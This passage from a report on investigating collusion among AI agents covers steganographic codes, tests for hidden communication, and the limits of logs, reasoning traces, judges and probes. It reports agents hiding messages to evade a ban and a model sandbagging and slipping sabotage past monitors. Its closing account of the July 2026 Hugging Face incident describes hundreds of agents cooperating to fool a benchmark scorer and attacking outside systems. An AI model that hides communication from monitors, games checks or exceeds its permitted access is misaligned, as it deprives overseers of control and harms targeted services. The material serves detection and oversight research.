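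*Eturas* suggests that when a component is sent an improper proposal, the investigator should first check whether the proposal was in the component's input, and then whether the component refused it, reported it or acted on it. A court has to infer from the surrounding facts whether a message influenced a travel agency, but an investigator can test a message's influence on an AI component by replaying the decision without it.

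The requirement of an agreement applies less well to AI systems. Courts tolerate tacit collusion partly because they have no workable remedy for it, since they can't order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices. A company can instruct its tester to ignore the code writer, or remove the channel between them, so it has less reason than a court to insist on proof of an agreement.

Legally, collusion also requires separate businesses. Under *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), a US company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire under Section 1, so two agents owned by one company wouldn't violate it by agreeing to skip a test. This limit resembles the one Reid and colleagues adopt. It suits rules meant to protect competition between businesses, but not a company's checks on its own agents.

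The amount of evidence required depends on what will be done with it. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court was concerned that weak claims would put defendants to great expense before trial. A company that wrongly separates two agents may lose only some efficiency, so it can act on a suspicion that a court would not accept. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) suggests that regulators may have to examine agents' instructions, reasoning traces and responses to past prices, as well as the prices themselves.

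The profit index applies only where investigators can calculate competitive and monopoly profits. Two monitors have no monopoly price, so investigators have to measure their gain against matched control runs.

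## Hidden communication: showing that a message carries more than it says

In *Eturas*, the court could read the message that announced the cap on discounts. An investigator of AI agents may instead have a log in which every message looks harmless, or one in which many messages make no sense. Neither log is enough to show hidden communication, which is communication whose content an observer is not meant to recognise.

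### What an observer can miss

A private channel is one that the observer can't read, such as the direct chat that *Colosseum* gave two of its agents. The messages on it may be in plain English, in which case an observer who gains access can understand them.

An observer can see every word of unfamiliar shorthand without knowing what it means. A nurse who writes "NPO" on a chart means that the patient mustn't eat or drink. A visitor won't understand the abbreviation, although the nurse isn't hiding anything.

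Researchers use the term steganography for hiding a code in ordinary text, where an observer understands the message and has no reason to think anything is missing. For example, a seller may truthfully remark that trade is slow, while some feature of the wording signals to a partner to keep its price high.

The choice of topic can also carry information. Suppose two sellers have agreed that any mention of the weather means "keep your price high". Rewording a remark about the weather won't remove the signal, because the new version still mentions the weather.

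### Why reading the messages may not be enough

The classic illustration of steganography is two prisoners who plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. In 1998, as Denamganaï explains, the cryptographer Christian Cachin measured how well such letters are concealed by comparing how often each possible message occurs with and without a code. The measure is relative entropy:

$$\varepsilon=\sum_z P_{\text{coded}}(z)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{coded}}(z)}{P_{\text{innocent}}(z)}$$

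If coded and innocent messages occur with the same frequencies, $\varepsilon$ is 0. Suppose an honest seller opens each day with one of two friendly remarks, chosen by a coin toss. A colluding seller uses the first remark when its partner should keep its price and the second when the partner should lower it. If the colluding seller needs each instruction equally often and in no regular order, its remarks look as random as the honest seller's. A monitor that reads only the remarks can then only guess whether a seller is colluding, however capable the monitor is.

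Now suppose the colluding seller needs the first remark 60% of the time. Then $\varepsilon$ is about 0.02. If a monitor sees one coded and one innocent message and has to pick the coded one, its chance of being right is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

or 60% in this case. The best it can actually do is 55%, by picking whichever message uses the first remark and tossing a coin if both or neither do. For independent messages the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so over ten remarks the limit rises to 82%. A long log can therefore expose an imperfect code that a single message would not. With perfect concealment $\varepsilon$ stays at 0 however long the log is, and Denamganaï notes that language models make perfect concealment possible for two parties that share a secret.

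A monitor also has to know what innocent messages look like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this requirement is circular for the written reasoning of language models, because nobody can collect innocent examples without first knowing which texts contain a code. Looking for strange text isn't a good substitute, because coded text can look normal and strange text can be a harmless by-product of training.

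The evidence must therefore come from something other than the messages, such as what the receiver does next. A log of the two sellers would show that the partner tends to lower its price after the second remark. But an investigator who didn't know the code would have to guess which feature of the wording mattered. Testing 200 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level would produce about ten false positives. Even a real association could have a common cause, such as a fall in demand that prompts both the remark and the lower price. Changing the wording and replaying the partner's decision avoids both problems.

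### The partner–outsider test

Denamganaï's test compares the suspected partner with the outsider, a fresh copy of the same model without the partner's private information. The investigator takes a recorded prompt that contains the speaker's message and has another model reword the message without changing its meaning. The partner and the outsider then each answer the prompt several times with the original message and several times with the reworded one.

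The change in a listener's behaviour is half the sum of the changes in how often it takes each action. For a listener $L$ and actions $a$:

$$\mathrm{PL}(L)=\text{average over turns of }\;\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a\left|p_L(a\mid\text{original})-p_L(a\mid\text{paraphrase})\right|$$

The result is the partner's change minus the outsider's:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{PL}(\text{partner})-\mathrm{PL}(\text{outsider})$$

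Suppose the partner keeps its price in 90% of replies to the original message and lowers it in 10%. After the paraphrase, it keeps its price in 30% and lowers it in 70%. Each frequency has changed by 0.6, so the partner's score is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the outsider's split between keeping and lowering changes from 50/50 to 45/55, its score is 0.05, and the gap between the two scores is 0.55.

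Subtracting the outsider's score controls for paraphrases that accidentally change the tone or meaning, because the outsider should react to those changes too. If only the partner reacts, that suggests it can use information in the wording that the outsider can't.

With five replies to each version, a listener that chose between two prices by tossing a coin would show an average change of about 0.25 even if the message had no effect. To correct separately for this chance variation, Denamganaï collects two sets of replies to the unchanged message and subtracts the difference between them from each listener's score.

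### Results from five kinds of market

Denamganaï ran the test in the auction market that Agrawal and colleagues had designed, with three sellers and three buyers trading for ten hours. Every agent used the model DeepSeek v4-flash. A script wrote seller A's messages using eight short remarks, each with two wordings that meant the same thing. In markets with a code, seller B had private instructions saying that the first letter of A's message meant either "keep your price" or "lower it".

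There were ten markets of each kind, and the analysis used 40 replayed hours per row of the table. For comparison, a monitor (Claude Haiku 5.5) read every seller's messages and judged whether the market contained collusion.

| Market | Partner–outsider gap (95% interval) | Markets the monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion between A and B | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
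| Shared reward, A states its intention openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and a code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code and a stated intention that agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
| Code and a stated intention that conflict | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

The last two rows come from the same ten markets, in which A's stated intention matched the code in some hours and contradicted it in others.

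The gap was large wherever there was a code and close to zero elsewhere. In an earlier run of the code condition, paraphrasing changed B's behaviour by 0.615 and the outsider's by 0.000, so the whole gap came from the change in B's behaviour. B obeyed the letter more often when A's words agreed with it (34 of 46 hours) than when they didn't (25 of 44).

An outsider that ignored all messages would also score zero, so Denamganaï checked whether the outsider reacted to A's openly stated intentions. It did, but replacing the message with other remarks changed its behaviour by only 0.05, with an interval that barely excluded zero. The outsider also raised its price in 89% of its replies to unchanged messages, which left little room to show a change. Denamganaï therefore also scored each reply against the listener's own usual price. The gap for the code alone was then 0.64, so the outsider's frequent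 price rises don't explain the result.

When the monitor read only A's messages, it found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. It could not have detected collusion from the neutral remarks, since the script produced the same mix of messages with and without a code. But it also missed A's stated intentions, which were in plain English.

When the monitor read all the sellers' messages, it flagged 9 of the 10 markets in which A and B had no arrangement, and fewer of the markets with only a code. It never named A and B as the colluding pair. Denamganaï counts the nine as false alarms, but the unscripted sellers in those markets talked openly about price floors, which could expose competitors to a price-fixing case. The label "no collusion" describes the instructions to A and B, so the monitor may have been right about the conversation as a whole. Still, the results show that its verdicts couldn't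 distinguish markets with a code from those without one.

### Limits of the test

The experiment was an easy case. B's private notes mentioned the code in all 40 coded hours that Denamganaï sampled in the earlier run, so anyone who could read those notes would have found the code without a test. The code also depended on a feature that paraphrasing nearly always destroys. Because A's messages came from a script and B got the code from its instructions, the results don't show that an AI agent would invent a code or keep one hidden. They come from one model in one simulated market, and neither agent knew about the test.

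The test can't detect codes that depend on meaning. If mentioning the weather is the signal, a good paraphrase preserves it, so the partner behaves as before and the gap is zero. An investigator could replace the whole remark with one on a different topic and compare the partner with the outsider. But the partner might react more strongly than the outsider for an innocent reason, such as trusting the speaker. Denamganaï similarly notes that the outsider may ignore a competitor's plain words because it distrusts them.

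A convention that every copy of a model already shares would also shrink the gap, because the outsider would understand it too. Denamganaï proposes adding an outsider from a different model provider. If the gap is larger with that outsider, the convention probably depends partly on the shared weights.

Shorthand causes another problem, which Denamganaï leaves for future work. Suppose two agents use "cold read" to mean an independent check. If the paraphraser knows this and writes "independent check", the partner will behave as before, but the outsider may understand the message for the first time and change its behaviour, so the gap could be negative. If the paraphraser doesn't know the term and writes "chilly reading", the partner may be confused while the outsider notices no difference. The gap would then be positive even though nobody had hidden anything. The paraphraser therefore has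 to understand the agents' vocabulary before a positive gap can count as evidence of a code.

Even a correctly detected code isn't necessarily collusive, since agents can have legitimate reasons for privacy. Agents with a shared reward can also collude without a code, and a test for hidden codes would miss them.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues measure what a receiver could learn from a message, whether or not it acts on it. They compare the receiver with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt some task with and without the message. If $U$ is how well a model does, for example its accuracy, the steganographic gap is

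$$\Delta_{\text{steg}}=\left[U_{\text{rec}}(\text{with})-U_{\text{rec}}(\text{without})\right]-\left[U_{\text{sen}}(\text{with})-U_{\text{sen}}(\text{without})\right]$$

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use code words while keeping track of a coin that was turned over repeatedly. Reading the coded reasoning raised the model's accuracy at naming the coin's final state by 52 percentage points. A sentinel trained without code words gained only about 4 points, so it missed 92% of the benefit. A sentinel trained on some of the same code words gained 37 points. In a related test, sentinels with more time to reason worked out the code more often, and the gap between them and the model shrank.

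The size of the gap therefore depends on the sentinel. A weak sentinel can produce a negative gap because it has more to gain from any help. The gap also depends on the task. When the researchers scrambled the words in some reasoning but left the numbers intact, a sentinel could still use the reasoning to answer mathematics questions, and the gap was near zero. With the same scrambling, the gap was large when the task was to find remarks about being tested, so an investigator who used only the mathematics questions would have missed the hidden remarks.

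The measure can also distinguish a private code from a message whose implication anyone could notice. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide from the summary alone. In the training data, applicants with English nationalities were always rejected and those with Welsh nationalities were always accepted. The model learned to convey nationality through a negative or positive tone, without naming it. But an untrained copy of the model predicted the decisions from the summaries just as accurately, at 88%, so the gap was not positive and the tone was not a private code.

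The steganographic gap and the partner–outsider gap can give different results. If B knows a code but has no reason to obey it, B can extract more from A's messages than a sentinel can, but B's prices stay the same when the wording changes. The steganographic gap is then positive and the partner–outsider gap is zero. A code based on topics could produce the same results, because the steganographic gap doesn't rely on paraphrasing. However, to measure the steganographic gap, an investigator has to choose a task that requires the hidden information, such as predicting which price A is signalling B to set. The partner–outsider test avoids that choice by using the partner's own decisions.

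Evidence that B acted on the code is more useful for an accusation of collusion than evidence that B could have read it. The steganographic gap is the better measure for deciding whether a monitor can understand a channel. But it gives less direct evidence of communication between agents, because in Anwar and colleagues' experiments one model both wrote and used the reasoning. They say the method extends easily to separate agents, but they did not test this.

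### Facebook's negotiating agents

Claims that AI systems have invented a private language usually begin with text that people find strange. In 2017, according to Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria' incompreensível* (2026), negotiation chatbots from Facebook's AI laboratory drifted into compressed, repetitive English.

That description concerns the form of the messages. The repetition could have stood for something, such as a quantity, or it could have been a meaningless habit that training never corrected. Denamganaï notes that agents that adapt to each other tend to drift from ordinary language, and calls this the benign version of a private convention. Lowe and colleagues showed that even a message that reliably reflects the sender's next move may have no effect on the receiver.

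An experimenter could test whether the repetitions carry information by changing their number and seeing whether the other agent's offers change. The same test could then be run with an agent from a separate training run. If only the original partner changed its offers, the pair would have a convention of their own. Calling that convention secret would require further evidence that its unusual form served to keep people from understanding it, since agents' language can also drift when nobody is watching.

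### Emergence AI's simulated worlds

A more elaborate claim followed in September 2026, when the New York company Emergence AI published results from a simulation called Emergence World 2. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) is one of many headlines about it. Angelo's *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (2026) describes the same study as showing collusion. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) disputes the secret-language reading.

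The simulation had eight worlds, each starting with ten agents that could talk, vote, manage resources and make tools. Seven worlds used a single model each and one used a mixture. Most ran for 16 days. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's paper on its first platform, argues that tests lasting minutes or hours are a poor match for systems that will run for weeks or months. This is a good reason to run long simulations, since a shared vocabulary needs time to develop.

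The published evidence consists mainly of new expressions, counts of their use and scores for how hard the messages were to understand. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* lists several expressions with their meanings. In the GPT world, agents used "clean null" 863 times to mean the verified absence of a signal. In the mixed world, they used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean an independent check that settled a dispute. The researchers could not work out what other phrases, such as "mouthless action-change", meant.

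The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, which draws on the full report, explains that other language models produced the difficulty scores by judging whether a technically trained observer could recover a message's general meaning. The scores therefore don't measure how often human readers tried and failed to understand a message. The Insider gives 40% of messages as opaque in the Gemini world, 35% in OpenAI's and 30% in Claude's. La Nación gives nearly 55%, 50% and over 40%, perhaps because it reports peaks and The Insider reports averages.

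Agents could also coin phrases without making their world hard to follow. The best-known expression, "ledger remembers who", was a reminder that the record preserves what each agent has done. It appeared almost 5,000 times in the Mistral world, where La Nación reports that opacity mostly stayed below 5%.

Most of this is consistent with unfamiliar shorthand. The researchers could read the whole conversation, and they worked out what many of the terms meant. According to ČT24's *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí*, the linguist Tony Thorne compared the messages to slang or professional jargon, which can bind a group together and exclude others. Another linguist, Niall Curry, suggested that agents may shorten their messages to save computing costs. According to the report itself, as cited by The Insider, shared jargon alone is not a sign of deliberate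 concealment. But Emergence's executive chairman, Satya Nitta, told *Science* there was clear evidence of agents trying to be less transparent than expected, according to Exame, which notes that the study has not been peer-reviewed.

The Insider's account describes no experiment that changed a message and measured what the receiver did. One could use a sentence from the Claude world about a paper that "ate three cold hands", which the researchers took to mean that three independent reviewers had checked it. An experimenter could replace the phrase with that translation and rerun the agents that received it. If they acted as before, the translation probably captured everything that affected their decisions. If agents from that world changed their behaviour but agents from elsewhere did not, the phrase may have carried something more.

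A fresh copy of Claude should also receive the original sentence, first without the world's public history and then with it. If it understood the sentence immediately, the phrase would not be private to the group. If it understood only after reading the history, a monitor could probably learn the vocabulary the same way. Having a single agent write notes to itself for 16 days would show whether the language needed a group. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) presents GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication evolves among AI agents, which may be suitable for these controls.

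El Dia's *Agentes de IA crean un lenguaje propio y complican el control humano* makes the strongest claim of concealment. It reports that agents in the Claude world tried to contact the outside world despite a ban, and began to encode their messages to get round it. Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο* adds that they stopped using the word "contact". Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that the researchers said agents tried to conceal their activities.

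If the agents replaced the word "contact" so that an observer would miss a forbidden plan, this was hidden communication. But the word could also have disappeared because they dropped the subject, or because the wording of the ban made them avoid the term. To tell these explanations apart, readers would need the text of the ban, the messages before and after it, and a record of what the recipients did. The experimenters could also run the same world without the ban. If "contact" disappeared there too, the ban would not explain its disappearance. If it disappeared only under the ban, they could put the word back into the recorded messages and check whether the recipients still took the same steps towards the outside world.

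## How far logs, reasoning traces, model judges and probes can be trusted

The tests proposed for Emergence World all start from a record of what the agents wrote and did. Investigators can also read the agents' written reasoning, have another language model judge a transcript, or use a probe to examine a model's internal states. Each of these sources can mislead investigators in a different way.

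### Action and message logs

A log can show that an agent sent a message, that another received it, and what each did next. This can rule out some explanations, since an agent can't have responded to a message it never received. But a log covers only the recorded channels, and it doesn't show why an agent acted.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, ran into these limits when it investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Its researchers had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, but some communication was missing, and agents had altered parts of some transcripts. There was also far too much to read, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable" (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

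Even a complete log may show little sign of collusion. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 runs, the researchers privately told some members to steer the vote towards the option that the evidence didn't support. In 57% of those runs, none of these colluders argued for that option in public before the vote.

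Mohsin and Rahman estimated how much the public discussion could reveal by labelling every member's position in every round and training a classifier on the labels. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the runs without collusion, the classifier caught 5% of the collusion attempts. They treat this as an upper limit on what anyone could detect by reading the discussion. But one of their language-model judges caught 25% at the same false-alarm rate, so the wording must carry information that the positions leave out.

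Checking log entries one at a time can also miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted actions (Chu, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*). Spera's example of the leaked customer records is one such case.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. If an agent writes that it will skip a test because its partner agreed to, an investigator has a specific claim to check. But a model can leave out a reason that affected its decision or give one that didn't. The investigator can test a stated reason by editing the reasoning and replaying the decision, as Fish and colleagues did with GPT-4's pricing plans.

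When a reasoning trace doesn't mention something, the omission is harder to interpret because its value as evidence depends on how often the model writes such things down. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent made a secret deal, and the trace doesn't mention one. If the model mentions its deals 90% of the time and never invents one, the chance falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If it mentions them only 40% of the time, the chance falls to 0.30/0.80, or about 38%.

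A reasoning trace that contains nothing incriminating now seems to be weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes in the reasoning.

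Most of these evasion results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade, so they are stronger evidence that it can evade than that it tends to. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports a decline on OpenAI's standard evaluations of how much incriminating information the reasoning contains.

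The decline may continue. In 2025, OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo. Reid and colleagues warn that training a model against the monitor can push collusion into less visible forms. A model's design could also weaken oversight. Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

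Agents may also act together without writing anything about it. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, studied pairs of agents that accepted or rejected each other's work. A bug kept the agents from sending enough information to check the work properly, but they sometimes accepted it anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, but a language-model judge found coordination in the agents' written justifications and reflections in only 2 of them. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may just have shown poor judgement, in which case they had no plan to write down.

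### Language models as judges

A language model can judge thousands of transcripts, but someone has to check its verdicts. The usual check compares them with labels from people, and the simplest comparison, the percentage of matching labels, is misleading when collusion is rare. Suppose two raters each mark 5 of 100 runs as collusive but never choose the same run. They agree on 90% of the runs without agreeing on a single case of collusion. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

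$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In the example, $p_e$ is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05.

Mohsin and Rahman used a language model to label which option each committee message argued for, and three people independently labelled 60 of the messages. The model matched the people's majority label 97% of the time, with a kappa of 0.93. Its kappa with each person ranged from 0.73 to 0.94, similar to the range between pairs of people (0.70 to 0.94). With only 60 messages, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 99%. The labelling task was also fairly easy, and a model that can tell which option a message supports may be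 unable to recognise collusion.

Mohsin and Rahman asked two models to judge collusion itself. Both had an AUROC of 0.97 when asked after the vote but only 0.67 when asked before it. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen collusive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote, so the judges may have been relying on the outcome.

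A leading definition can also determine a judge's verdict. If the instructions describe collusion as "secret coordination, often disguised as ordinary teamwork", the judge could treat ordinary teamwork as evidence of collusion. Separate questions are safer, such as whether the agents proposed a joint action, whether a rule forbade it and who gained from it. People given the same definition may make the same mistake as the model, so a high kappa between their labels and the model's doesn't rule out the problem.

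An investigator can measure the effect by collecting transcripts, including some from agents that had no opportunity to collude, and having the judge assess them all under each of the two definitions. If the second definition produces more accusations, the wording caused the difference. Transcripts known to be free of collusion are useful even with a neutral definition, as Denamganaï's check of a market monitor showed.

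### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It might therefore detect collusion that leaves no trace in the messages. Rose and colleagues built the NARCBench benchmark to test this. In its core scenarios, four agents discuss a case and vote between two options. In half the runs, two of the agents have a private channel for planning and instructions to steer the vote.

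The researchers trained a probe to distinguish the colluders' activations from those of honest agents in the same runs. They tried five ways of scoring the whole group. One subtracts the average of the two lowest probe scores from the average of the two highest.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Core scenarios from subject areas left out of training | 1.00 (best method on each of four models) |
| Blackjack with hidden signals | 0.99 to 1.00 (best method on each model) |
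| Six new kinds of task, such as code review and news framing | 0.72 to 0.93 (best method on each model) |
| Acceptance of unchecked work, with no instruction to collude | 0.49 to 0.73 (five methods, one model) |

The blackjack result is impressive because the collusion was hard to detect from the messages. One agent counted cards and signalled the count to its partner through table talk, using a code the two had agreed privately. Claude Sonnet, reading the conversation, caught only 11 of the 20 collusive runs, even when given examples from the probes' training data.

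The best method varied, so a user who must choose one in advance may do worse than the table suggests. On the six new kinds of task, for example, comparing the agents' activations with one another was the best method for GPT-OSS 20B (0.72) but did slightly worse than guessing for Qwen3 32B (0.48). Rose and colleagues also kept only the runs in which both colluders clearly coordinated and carried out their plan, and less clear cases may be harder to detect.

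Mohsin and Rahman point out that every colluder in NARCBench had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. They added agents that received the same instructions and refused. A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A new probe trained with refusers among its honest examples separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the text the model processed.

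This removal also gave the probe unfamiliar input, which may explain part of the fall. In another test, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts and let them choose whether to join. A probe trained on those choices still scored 0.73 after the removal, so the activations seem to contain some information about the decision. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into a model's weights instead of stating it in a prompt. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. They interpret the results to mean that probes mostly detect an active collusive goal, whether or not the agent acts on it.

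Probes may be much less useful when nobody has given the agents such a goal. On a set of runs in which agents colluded openly without instructions, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing, while a simple classifier based on the words in the messages scored 0.89.

### How often an alarm is right

A detector that performs well in tests can still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose 1% of runs involve collusion, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 runs, it catches 90 of the 100 collusive ones and also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

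$$\frac{90}{90+495}\approx 0.15$$

On a benchmark where half the runs are collusive, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The next table applies this calculation to published results, assuming that 1% of runs are collusive and that the detectors perform as they did in the tests.

| Detector | Collusive runs caught | Honest runs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
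| Rose and colleagues' best method on new kinds of task | 38% | 1% | 28% |
| Mohsin and Rahman's probe trained on free choices | 45% | 1% | 31% |
| The same probe with a stricter threshold | 24% | 0.1% | 71% |

With the stricter threshold, most alarms are right, but the probe misses three-quarters of the collusive runs. A second detector could help confirm an alarm. If two detectors like the one in the first example made independent errors, about 77% of the runs that both flagged would be collusive. But two judges that run on the same model may make the same errors, in which case their agreement would add much less evidence.

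Estimating a low false-alarm rate takes many honest runs. Rose and colleagues' set of new tasks has at most 36 honest runs, so a 1% false-alarm rate there means the detector flagged none of them. With zero false alarms in 36 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. The rate can also change from one task to another. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee votes and code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced them in 2.5% of runs in one direction and 4.0% in the other.

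### What a clean result can rule out

A test's power is the probability that it detects collusion when collusion is present. Without that figure, "we found no collusion" could mean that the agents behaved well or that the test was weak. If 1% of runs are collusive and a detector catches 38% of those, an auditor who checks 100 runs would detect no collusion about 68% of the time. The auditor would need about 790 runs for a 95% chance of catching at least one case.

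Power also has to be measured on the kind of collusion in question. A probe that catches agents instructed to collude may have almost no power against agents that drift into collusion. Agents that know about a monitor may also be harder to catch. When Mohsin and Rahman told the agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal states, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. A useful report of a test that found no collusion would therefore give the type of collusion tested, the share the test would have caught, the false-alarm rate and what the agents knew about the monitoring.

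### Access and independent investigation

The questions an investigator can answer depend on what the system's operator provides.

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| What passed between the agents? | Messages and files from every channel |
| Was the coordination forbidden, and who gained? | Prompts, rules and scoring |
| Did a message or a written reason affect a decision? | The recorded input, and the ability to rerun the same model on edited versions |
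| Do the agent's internal states suggest a collusive goal? | The model's weights, or activations from the company that runs it |
| Did training produce the behaviour? | Training data, and the ability to retrain the model without parts of it |

Investigators who can't rerun agents may have to settle for a weaker claim. Rose and colleagues' strict definition of collusion requires that an agent would not have taken the collusive action if a message had been removed. Monitors can't always test this, so in practice Rose and colleagues use a looser definition based on correlation.

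Customers who use a closed model through an online service can't run probes on it, but the provider can. Investigators who have the exact text and the same weights can recompute the activations later, so they don't need to have stored them. The stored activations in Mohsin and Rahman's study took up about 120 GB.

The company whose model is under investigation controls much of this access. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least to review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Aviation and healthcare already have formal systems for reporting accidents and near misses,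 as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out.

METR wants investigators to establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent deceived people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants them to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR asks for complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

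METR's own investigation of the attack was much narrower and did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's planned remedy. Two METR researchers and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. METR says it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

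## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: which labels the evidence supports

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, several hundred agents that OpenAI was testing attacked it together. METR and OpenAI each published a report on August 26, and the two reports give enough detail to check every label against the same events.

### From a request for help to an attack

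The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Many had impossible tasks, because in an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs the intended flaw doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

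On July 8, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave text in a shared store of software packages, where other agents would see it, and posted a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised board, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag without exploiting the program. But some had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way, so hundreds of agents worked together on ways to fool the scorer. Most of those that turned to Hugging Face were looking for information about how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of July 11, about 700 had joined the attack. Early the next day many runs stopped at once, for reasons METR could not establish, and on July 13 Hugging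 Face shut out the remaining agents.

OpenAI's version of the benchmark checked only the flag and had no such scorer, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

### What the investigators could see

METR spent six days on site and studied events from June 26 to July 13, though nearly all its transcripts date from July 7 or later. It did not study the boards that agents had used during training since May, or the week after July 13, when agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. Of the two accounts, only OpenAI's covers those periods.

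The evidence for the period METR studied is nearly complete. OpenAI initially chose about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It later supplied a much larger set. To check how complete that set was, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors. It traced 93 to a specific action and another six to a likely author. A sample of that size can't rule out that about 5% of messages came from agents missing from the set. Parts of many transcripts are also missing, so METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the main board. Some agents also communicated outside that board.

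The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so METR reconstructed the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. METR tested this method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error of hours could make an agent appear to have originated an idea it had copied.

METR delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack; an internal research model ran the rest. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. METR also found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR worries that it exaggerated how impressive and coordinated they were, and can't rule out that it lied. Such exaggeration would favour the labels "coordinated" and "emergent", so message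 counts and quoted messages deserve more trust than the model's summaries.

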